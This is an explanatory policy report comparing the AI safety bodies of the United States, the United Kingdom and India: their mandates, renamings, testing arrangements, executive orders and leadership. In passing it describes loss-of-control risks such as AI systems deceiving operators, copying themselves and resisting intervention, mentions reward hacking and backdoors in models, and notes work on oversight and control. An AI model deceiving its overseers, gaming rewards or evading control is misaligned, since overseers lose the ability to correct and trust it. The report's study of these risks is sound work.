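# National AI safety efforts in the United States, the United Kingdom and India compared

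## What is a national AI safety effort, and why compare these three countries?

A national AI safety effort is a government's work to find out what advanced AI can do, limit the harm it may cause, and keep people in control of it. Since late 2023, several governments have given part of this work to a specialised public body. The United States, the United Kingdom and India each have one, although India's still exists more on paper than in practice. The US body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which has had two earlier names. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The UK body is the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. India's is the IndiaAI Safety Institute, part of the IndiaAI Mission,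 the government's programme to build up AI in the country.

In the American name, "Super Intelligence" is another term for "Artificial Intelligence". President Trump ordered federal agencies in late September 2026 to make the substitution, and for now his order defines the two terms identically, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

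Governments worry most about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The countries that met at Bletchley Park, near London, in November 2023 used a similar definition. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as published by the UK government, refers to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Because the definition is relative, a frontier model of 2023 would be unremarkable now. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters. Anyone can then run or change these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them.

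### Misuse, loss of control and everyday harm

Officials use the one word "safety" for problems that have little in common.

Misuse requires a person who intends harm. The usual examples are cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons, and the worry is that a model could let an amateur do what used to take an expert, or help an expert work faster. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, gives testers a usable criterion: whether a system can "meaningfully lower barriers for a human attacker". Testers therefore have to compare what an attacker can do with the model and what the same attacker can do without it. A model that recites dangerous facts from a textbook may add very little.

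Loss of control, which needs no attacker, occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop or correct it. The same paper lists the abilities that would make this possible: deceiving human operators, copying itself without help, and adapting when people try to intervene. In 2023 the British government attributed the concern to "some experts", but by 2026 its own institute shared it. In a letter of 29 November 2026 to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned, while calling itself highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also told him that it had no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global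 action*. The institute's staff test frontier models for a living, but their warning is a forecast, and nobody can check it in the way they can check whether a model will write working malware.

Everyday harms come from systems in ordinary use, such as a hiring tool that marks down one group of applicants or a chatbot that encourages someone to hurt himself. India's government puts this kind of risk first. In December 2025, the junior IT minister Jitin Prasada told parliament that AI could harm individuals and society through bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency, according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*. Such harms are easier to observe than the other two kinds because they are already happening, but much of the evidence appears only after a system is released, in complaints and usage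 data.

Deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, sound or video, are hard to place in any such scheme. They are an everyday harm when they spread falsehoods on social media, and misuse when criminals use them to steal money. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* in February 2025, Kyle, then the British technology secretary, described how fraudsters posed as bank officials on a live video call and stole $25 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, puts AI-generated content under malicious use, with cyber attacks and weapons. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, with unreliability, and has a third class for systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. It has no separate heading for bias. How a government classifies a problem decides which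 office handles it and whether a testing body ever examines it.

### Testing, research, standards and law

A government has four main tools against these risks.

The first is testing. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body runs such tests before the model's public release. Developers also test their own models, but the UK government argued in 2023 that government should test them too, because outsiders could not verify the companies' results and because tests bearing on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold. It acknowledged that evaluators may underestimate a system, since failing to draw out a capability does not show that the capability is absent. The institute would therefore never certify a model as "safe" or take responsibility for decisions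 to release one. Testers also need access to the model, which developers can refuse unless the law requires them to grant it.

Governments can also pay for research that companies neglect. India relies on this more than the other two countries do. *India Takes the Lead* (IndiaAI, 2025) describes its institute's hub-and-spoke design, in which a small central body coordinates and universities and private partners carry out the projects. One early project, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, concerns machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. By February 2026 the government had selected 13 projects, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

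A technical standard is an agreed specification or procedure, such as one for running an evaluation or reporting its result. It is normally voluntary but becomes binding when a law or purchasing contract requires it, so the people who write a voluntary standard may be drafting part of a later law.

Law is the only one of the four that can compel. A binding rule carries a penalty or another legal consequence for those who break it, while a voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, which no court or regulator can enforce as such. India already has binding rules on deepfakes and misinformation. Its IT Rules of 2021 require social media platforms to act promptly to remove them and make the platforms liable if they do not, according to the government magazine New India Samachar (2026). For AI more broadly, Indian ministers favour what they call a techno-legal approach, in which technical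 safeguards partly take the place of legislation. In October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Outlook Business' *Govt To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper In A Month* reports that he called it the base for the regulation to come.

In the United States, both Congress and the states legislate on AI, which raises the question of whether federal law displaces state law, known as pre-emption. An executive order of June 2026 also created a category called the "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber capabilities pass a government threshold.

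The three bodies test AI systems, support research and help write standards. None of them has the fourth tool, compulsion, which they leave to legislatures and regulators.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The institutes date from the Bletchley summit. On 2 November 2023, the summit's second day, Britain made its four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce permanent as the world's first AI Safety Institute, as the UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States set up its own institute inside NIST the same month, under an executive order from President Biden. Japan followed in February 2024.

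India's effort began later than the other two and developed differently. India joined the Bletchley Declaration, but it was not among the governments named in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from the session at which leaders and companies discussed testing frontier models. In October 2024, officials of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) consulted companies, universities and civil society groups about an Indian institute. Participants told the Hindustan Times that the institute would not be a regulator and that its frameworks would not be binding (*Govt mulls setting up Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, announced the institute on 30 January 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

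The word "safety" began to disappear elsewhere two weeks later, when Kyle renamed the British body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected the institute's focus on weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that its work would not change. This was only partly right, because the institute dropped biased outputs and systemic discrimination, which the 2023 paper had listed among the things to evaluate. But security had been in scope from the beginning, and in Munich Kyle still named loss of control among the subjects his researchers wanted to understand.

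The United States changed course more sharply. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also removed "safety" from the American institute's name, complaining of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, as Investing News Network reported in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. As of late November 2026, the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directed the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and on rival countries' systems, including any hidden backdoors in them. The mandate did not list loss of control separately.

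As host of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India shifted the focus to how AI could reach people it had so far served poorly, in their own languages, and to who would control the computing power behind it. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted references to "AI safety" in the declarations of the four summits since 2023 and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The count is a rough gauge, since one of the seven working groups in New Delhi was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the downward trend is clear.

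Britain has since partly reversed its shift from safety to security. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI, and he promised to make this a top priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Trump had dismissed the need for such guardrails in September, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV.

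The host departments are changing too. Burnham's government moved the UK institute to the centre of government in July 2026, as part of the reorganisation that the Cabinet Office described in *Machinery of Government changes*. In October, CNA relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials of the US centre out of the Commerce Department (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The table shows the position in early December 2026, or at an earlier date where the latest firm information is older.

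| | US centre | UK institute | Indian institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founded** | November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | Announced 30 January 2025; formal constitution still ahead on 7 October 2026 |
| **Host department** | Commerce Department, within NIST | Cabinet Office, following the reorganisation of July 2026 | MeitY, through the IndiaAI Mission |
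| **Main priority** | National security risks of commercial models (cyber, biological, chemical); assessment of rival countries' systems | Serious risks with security implications; human control of AI | Research, draft standards and testing methods for trustworthy AI suited to India |
| **Legal powers** | None to compel in its published mandate; voluntary agreements and standards | None; not a regulator and no say over releases, under its founding paper | None; planned as a non-regulatory body that advises regulators |

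The founding date of India's institute is uncertain because official statements differ on whether it has been established yet. In November 2025, the government wrote in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that the IndiaAI Mission "has instituted" the institute. Three months later, the Press Information Bureau wrote that India "is establishing" it. In October 2026, the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, still described its formal constitution as yet to come, as reported by Ayush (2026) in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*. Shrivastava's statement deserves the most weight because it is the latest and he runs the programme.

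### Why these three

The three bodies look similar on paper because they have overlapping tasks and no power to compel. Comparing them is useful because their countries have very different relationships to the companies that build frontier models.

Most of those companies are American. Of the ten that took part in the Bletchley session on testing, eight were American, and a ninth, Google DeepMind, is a London firm with an American owner. The US government could therefore impose legal duties directly on most frontier developers, so if it relies on voluntary agreements instead, it does so by choice.

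Britain has less of a choice, because nearly everything its institute wants to test belongs to a foreign company. The government calls the institute the best-funded body of its kind in the world, but in September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had withheld its latest model from it. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that collaboration with Anthropic continued and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. Both accounts can be true, because companies decide what a tester without legal powers can see, and it may have excellent access to one company's models and none to another's newest. Britain is the best available case of how much a government can achieve through expertise and goodwill.

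India is one of the world's largest markets for AI, but its model industry is young, and homegrown foundation models are still an aim of the IndiaAI Mission. Meanwhile, foreign firms are building there on a large scale. Amazon alone has committed ₹2.9 lakh crore to cloud infrastructure and AI by 2030. (A crore, the unit used in Indian budgets, is ten million, so the sum is 2.9 trillion rupees.) India's possible leverage is its market, which no large developer would readily give up, but it has not yet built the means to use that leverage. An opinion article in Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, complained in October 2026 that no Indian body had the sole task of testing the models offered to Indian users. Most countries buy their AI from abroad and have no testers of their own, so India's position is probably closer to theirs than America's or Britain's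 is.

Any such comparison is difficult because the result depends on what is measured. If countries are judged on testing frontier models, India will seem to do almost nothing, because its binding rules deal with deepfakes on platforms and its research money goes to problems such as bias. The UK institute would do badly on a measure of everyday harm, because it deliberately stopped working on bias.

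The three governments also do not act independently of one another. The US centre's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If the UK or India decides that voluntary access is not enough and requires it by law, the US centre, which works with developers on testing, also has instructions to resist rules it considers excessive.

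## Who is responsible for AI safety in the US government?

No single US official is responsible for AI safety. The US centre tests models and helps to write standards, but Congress has not put its duties into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Since June 2026, three other bodies have been under orders to build a separate, classified testing system: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects military networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. Since October, a White House task force under the director of national intelligence has been working out what the government as a whole should do about AI.

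### Three names in three years

The centre still exists, although the order that led to its creation is no longer in force. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A month later, after reports of coming layoffs at the institute, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, told Fortune (2025) that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI.

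Commerce Secretary Lutnick kept the institute in June 2025 but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His rhetoric suggested a purge was coming, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as "more or less the same", and its standing rose for about a year. CAISI inherited testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 the government added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

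CAISI became CAISSI, its third name, under Trump's order on terminology, Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the order covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. It does not change the wording of statutes, which only Congress can do. NIST edited its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), the following afternoon, and the National Science Foundation now describes itself in *Super Intelligence* as a major funder of "SI research". The centre's work therefore appears under three names, with "AI" in older documents and "SI" in newer ones.

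### What each renaming did to the mandate

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out six duties in June 2025. The list NIST displayed in late November 2026 has the same six in the same order. The table compares them with what FedScoop reported in 2025 had carried over from the AI Safety Institute.

| Duty | June 2025, compared with the AI Safety Institute | November 2026, compared with June 2025 |
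|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines for securing AI systems and help industry with voluntary standards | Kept | NIST's Information Technology Laboratory no longer named as partner |
| Sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks | Kept | "AI" changed to "SI" |
| Assess the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Rivalry with other countries probably added | "AI" changed to "SI" |
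| Look for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors in adversaries' systems | Probably added | "AI" changed to "SI" |
| Develop and run evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept | No change of substance |
| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and secure US dominance of international standards | Probably added | Information Technology Laboratory no longer named as partner |

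Lutnick's statement lists the centre's duties from then on without identifying which were new, so the additions can only be inferred. The likely ones all concern other countries, though they involve very different problems. On behalf of American industry, the centre now has to watch for adversaries' AI systems, backdoors planted by foreign states, and regulations passed in Brussels or Delhi.

The language of the six duties shows what the government dropped in 2025 more clearly than the tasks do. The word "safety" appears in none of them. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes a broader shift away from safety, meaning building human values into AI, and towards security, meaning protecting AI from outside threats such as cyber attacks. The focus on "demonstrable risks" also gives priority to harms that a tester can show in a laboratory today over those that more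 capable systems might cause later.

The staff's work is somewhat wider than this. *Careers at CAISSI*, a NIST page updated on 30 September 2026, lists "reward hacking" among the risks that the agent security team assesses. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, and researchers who worry about loss of control study it closely. The page mentions seventeen further tasks from Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, including coordination between agencies and research on how to measure AI systems.

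Almost nothing changed between CAISI and CAISSI except the vocabulary. The laboratory no longer appears on the list, but that may only be because the centre now reports directly to NIST's director.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump assigned the security agencies their role in AI safety on 2 June 2026, in an order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order is based on the premise that AI models are becoming good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which makes them useful to both attackers and defenders.

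It begins with the government's own defences. Within 30 days, by 2 July, the military and the committee that oversees national security systems had to prioritise protecting their networks. CISA had to issue binding directives for civilian agencies and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. By the same date, the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the White House's national cyber director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse would keep participants from all scanning the same software, check the flaws they found, and decide which to fix first.

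The order also gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to create classified tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. They were to use those tests to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and CISA's director, among others.

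By the same deadline, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protection for its trade secrets. The company and the government can then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early and use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

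The 30-day period ends with the release to those partners, and the order sets no interval between that release and the public one. Officials cannot stop a launch under this scheme. The order states that its section on models does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other permission requirement for releasing a model.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a legal analysis by the law firm Skadden, that the order contains no penalty for companies that don't take part, but that those companies may find it harder to win government contracts or to be chosen as trusted partners. Participation could therefore be less voluntary in practice for a large developer with federal customers.

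The order does not mention the US centre. It mentions NIST's director only as the person through whom the Commerce Secretary is consulted. The centre's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, so a classified process led by other agencies is largely outside it.

The design has some publicly visible weaknesses. The test for a covered model considers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could give dangerous help to someone making a pathogen would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined the category too narrowly or if 30 days proved too short. It also noted that the order provided no new money and that the Treasury's 2027 budget request did not specifically seek any for the clearinghouse. CISA was poorly equipped to help, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute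 at New York University. It had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, and had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

Whether the agencies met their deadlines is still unclear. The Congressional Research Service's review, published on 9 July, a week after the first deadline, listed the tasks and their due dates but did not record any as finished. The benchmarks due on 1 August are classified, so the agencies could have completed them without announcing it. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing while the agencies implemented the order, and it had still not resumed in November. This is only weak evidence of delay, because the pause may have continued after the agencies implemented the order.

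The Trump administration has not relied only on voluntary cooperation. On 12 June, ten days after the order, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling the company to suspend exports of its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models and to keep foreign nationals from using them. The administration said it feared that foreign intelligence services could obtain the models and use them for cyber attacks. Anthropic disabled access to both, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The restrictions were temporary, but they showed that the Commerce Secretary could restrict access to frontier models even though the testing centre he oversees has no power to compel companies.

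### What did the White House stop the centre from publishing?

A week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. His office published the letter four days later (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help all later researchers, and that CAISI had become a trusted resource for the leading AI companies. He also argued that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses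 avoid unsafe Chinese models, a point likely to appeal to this White House.

Budd accepted much of the security case for secrecy. He praised the NSA's expertise. He also wrote that nobody could ignore the risk of adversaries stealing American technology, or of hostile states corrupting training data and covertly giving models malicious instructions. He asked only that the centre work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible".

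The case for secrecy is strongest before a model is released. If a report showed that an unreleased model could break into a common type of software, foreign intelligence services would learn what to steal and where to look for flaws before the software's owners had repaired it. The framework for trusted partners exists to give those owners a head start. The argument weakens once the model is on sale, because a hostile state can then run its own tests, while American hospitals and banks mostly cannot. The government can also publish the results but keep the tests secret, so that developers cannot train their models on the answers.

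CAISI published a full evaluation of a Chinese model more than five weeks after officials had reportedly told it to stop. Z.ai released the open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, a week after the reported instruction. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and published the findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Most of the tests it used were public, but it kept some private.

Yet on 8 November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) stated that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". It dated Congress's questions about the halt to August, although Budd had written in June.

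These accounts could be reconciled if the instruction covered only American models. Reporting on adversaries' systems is among the centre's duties, and an unflattering report on a Chinese model embarrasses no American company. The *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) only half fits this explanation, however. It assesses a Chinese model, but for comparison it includes a table of scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, including their scores at exploiting software flaws. If the aim was to keep the offensive abilities of American models out of print, this table should not have been published. CAISI had tested versions of the three American models with some safeguards switched off, which the public could not obtain.

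The two evaluations that Budd cited as examples of the centre's public work, from September 2025 and May 2026, both concerned DeepSeek's models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had never provided for public transparency about testing. An instruction that exempted Chinese models would therefore have removed little of the public work that Budd praised.

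Most likely, the White House stopped separate public reports on American frontier models in June, but the centre could still publish on a Chinese model in July. Assessments of both kinds seem to have stopped after that. In late November, the news section of the centre's home page still displayed the GLM-5.2 assessment, which was by then four months old. The Associated Press's description is accurate for the autumn but not for June and July. The instruction is known only from press reports, so its exact scope remains uncertain.

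Testing seems to have continued, though the public no longer sees the results. The September careers page still describes staff who evaluate companies' most capable models before release and write briefings for officials.

### Three directors in a year

The centre had trouble keeping a leader throughout this period. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, the Associated Press reported. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced him the same month and resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's departure on Monday 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The department gave no reason, and although this was the first working day after the GLM-5.2 assessment appeared, the timing alone doesn't show that the two were connected.

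Arvind Raman then took over as the centre's acting director. He already led NIST and had previously been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In November he still led both NIST and the centre. The centre formally reports to NIST's director, so for now Raman is his own supervisor. The centre had already lost staff, and none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September.

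In practice, the centre may also answer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Their account fits the October report of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials out of the Commerce Department. Congress can summon NIST's director and ask what he decided, but informal arrangements leave few records, so it will struggle to find out what a White House aide suggested to him.

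### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after technology executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force is a task force of officials and has no statutory authority.

Its chair is Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August and led the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term. He has three vice chairs:

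- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.
- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
- Scott Kupor runs the federal government's personnel office and was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, take part from outside government. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which employs the government's most experienced public testers of AI.

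The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its report is due around 12 February 2027 and will go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to press accounts of the charter, the force must address AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of regulating too much. The charter also raises, only as a question for study at this stage, whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. Such a requirement would be a departure for an administration that has relied on promises.

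At the October meeting, Clayton and Cairncross took charge of following up the accord with the companies. Michael is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches and other incidents. The force also asked the president's science advisers for a separate report on risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and what it calls "model control and accountability". The third subject puts loss of control, which the centre's mandate does not list, back on the government's agenda under another name. The White House said the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, Bloomberg reported.

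Kupor has been the most explicit of the four about checking what companies claim. He said on 12 October that the government would not simply rely on companies to report that their work was done, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to verify and enforce. He did not explain which officials would verify the claims, and without a new statute they seem to have nothing to enforce except existing laws, such as product liability.

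Two House Democrats were sceptical. Lori Trahan complained that the force had no durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. The concern about durability is fair, since the president created the force by announcement and a president can dissolve it the same way. But the force brings together the vice president and the heads of the main security agencies, which the centre could never have done.

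### Independence or influence?

People who follow the centre disagree about whether closeness to the White House will ruin it or rescue it.

Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that are inconvenient for the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would run such powerful institutions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argued that by putting an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official at the head of the task force, the administration is treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence partly answers Toh, because consumer protection is his agency's job. But the publication halt supports the broader complaint about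 secrecy, which had already replaced open reporting before the new arrangement began.

The opposing view is that the centre was weak when it was far from the president. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also has to compete with many others for attention. Transformer noted that the White House's first response to Anthropic's Mythos model involved the cyber director, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and several White House aides, among others. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies have also been seeking a larger part in evaluating models. Testers who work near the president could warn him directly, and his support could bring them money that they would never get as a small unit of a standards agency.

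The critics probably overstate how much independence the centre had to lose. Even when it answered to NIST alone, the administration could fire one director within days and suppress the centre's reports. Its duties rest on a Commerce Secretary's statement, which a later secretary can replace. Its main protection was NIST's reputation for neutral measurement, which persuaded companies to hand over unreleased models. If companies begin to suspect that test results will serve a political purpose, they could cooperate less, since no law requires them to continue.

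There is little evidence so far to support the hope that the new reporting line will bring the American centre money and influence. By early November the centre still had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing. Britain's institute moved to the centre of government in July and still warned the prime minister in November, in a letter the press could read, that control of AI might fail, so closeness to power is not the decisive difference between the two. The American centre would need the same freedom to deliver bad news in public, but at present it needs the White House's permission to do so.

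## What does the UK's AI Security Institute do, and what is it for?

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test advanced AI models, look for ways to make them safer and tell ministers what they learn. They publish much of their work, which the American centre has stopped doing. But they cannot make a company hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. By late 2026, British politicians were arguing about whether that should change.

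### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a team that Rishi Sunak's government assembled in 2023, first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses.) Sunak later told The New York Times that he wanted government testers because "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." The Indian Express also published the Times's profile of the institute, under the title *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

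The taskforce became the institute at Bletchley that November and grew quickly. By February 2024 it had taken on 23 new researchers in about four months and had begun testing models before their release, according to a progress report listed by the institute. In April it released Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations, for anyone to use. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers. *Director AISI*, the institute's job advertisement of June 2026, put its staff at about 200, more than 100 of them technical.

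### What the new name changed

When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit. Kyle said in Munich that this reflected what the staff already did, since they were scientists and not politicians.

The institute also took on new work on crime when it was renamed. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute, announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute was also to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security.

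The institute still studies politics and speech. It has investigated whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, how conversational AI changes people's opinions, and why models flatter their users. These projects examine how a system affects the person using it. The institute's remit does not cover whether AI treats groups of people fairly, such as whether a hiring tool marks down a job applicant because of her sex. In February 2026 the institute also published a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity, which has little to do with security in the usual sense.

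### Which department does it answer to?

The institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. Andy Burnham broke up DSIT in July 2026, soon after becoming prime minister, and the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the institute. Two days later the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed the institute more precisely in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses 10 Downing Street. In mid-November the institute described itself on the government's website as part of the Cabinet Office. Its own website still named DSIT at the end of that month, but this was out of date.

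Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends Cabinet and leads a new AI Taskforce. Unlike the 2023 body with a similar name, it is meant to use AI for economic growth and better public services. Its chair, Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister. Neither of the July announcements names the minister the institute's director reports to. The people who warn about AI and the people charged with spreading it through the public sector still work in the same office, as they did in DSIT, but they are now closer to the prime minister.

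In the move, cyber policy went to the culture department, which separated it from AI security work for the first time, as the cybersecurity news site The Record reported. The split is awkward for the institute, which spends much of its time on hacking. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found it hard to see the reason for dismantling DSIT and warned of the uncertainty that such changes cause. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre still cooperate. In October they were working out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

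### Who leads it?

The director is Henry de Zoete, whose appointment UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he was the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and led the work on both the Bletchley summit and the creation of the institute. The Labour government has therefore appointed a director who helped create the institute under the Conservatives.

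He is its third director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that the first, Oliver Ilott, was promoted within DSIT in 2025 and that Adam Beaumont came from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ to replace him as interim director. Beaumont has since gone back to GCHQ.

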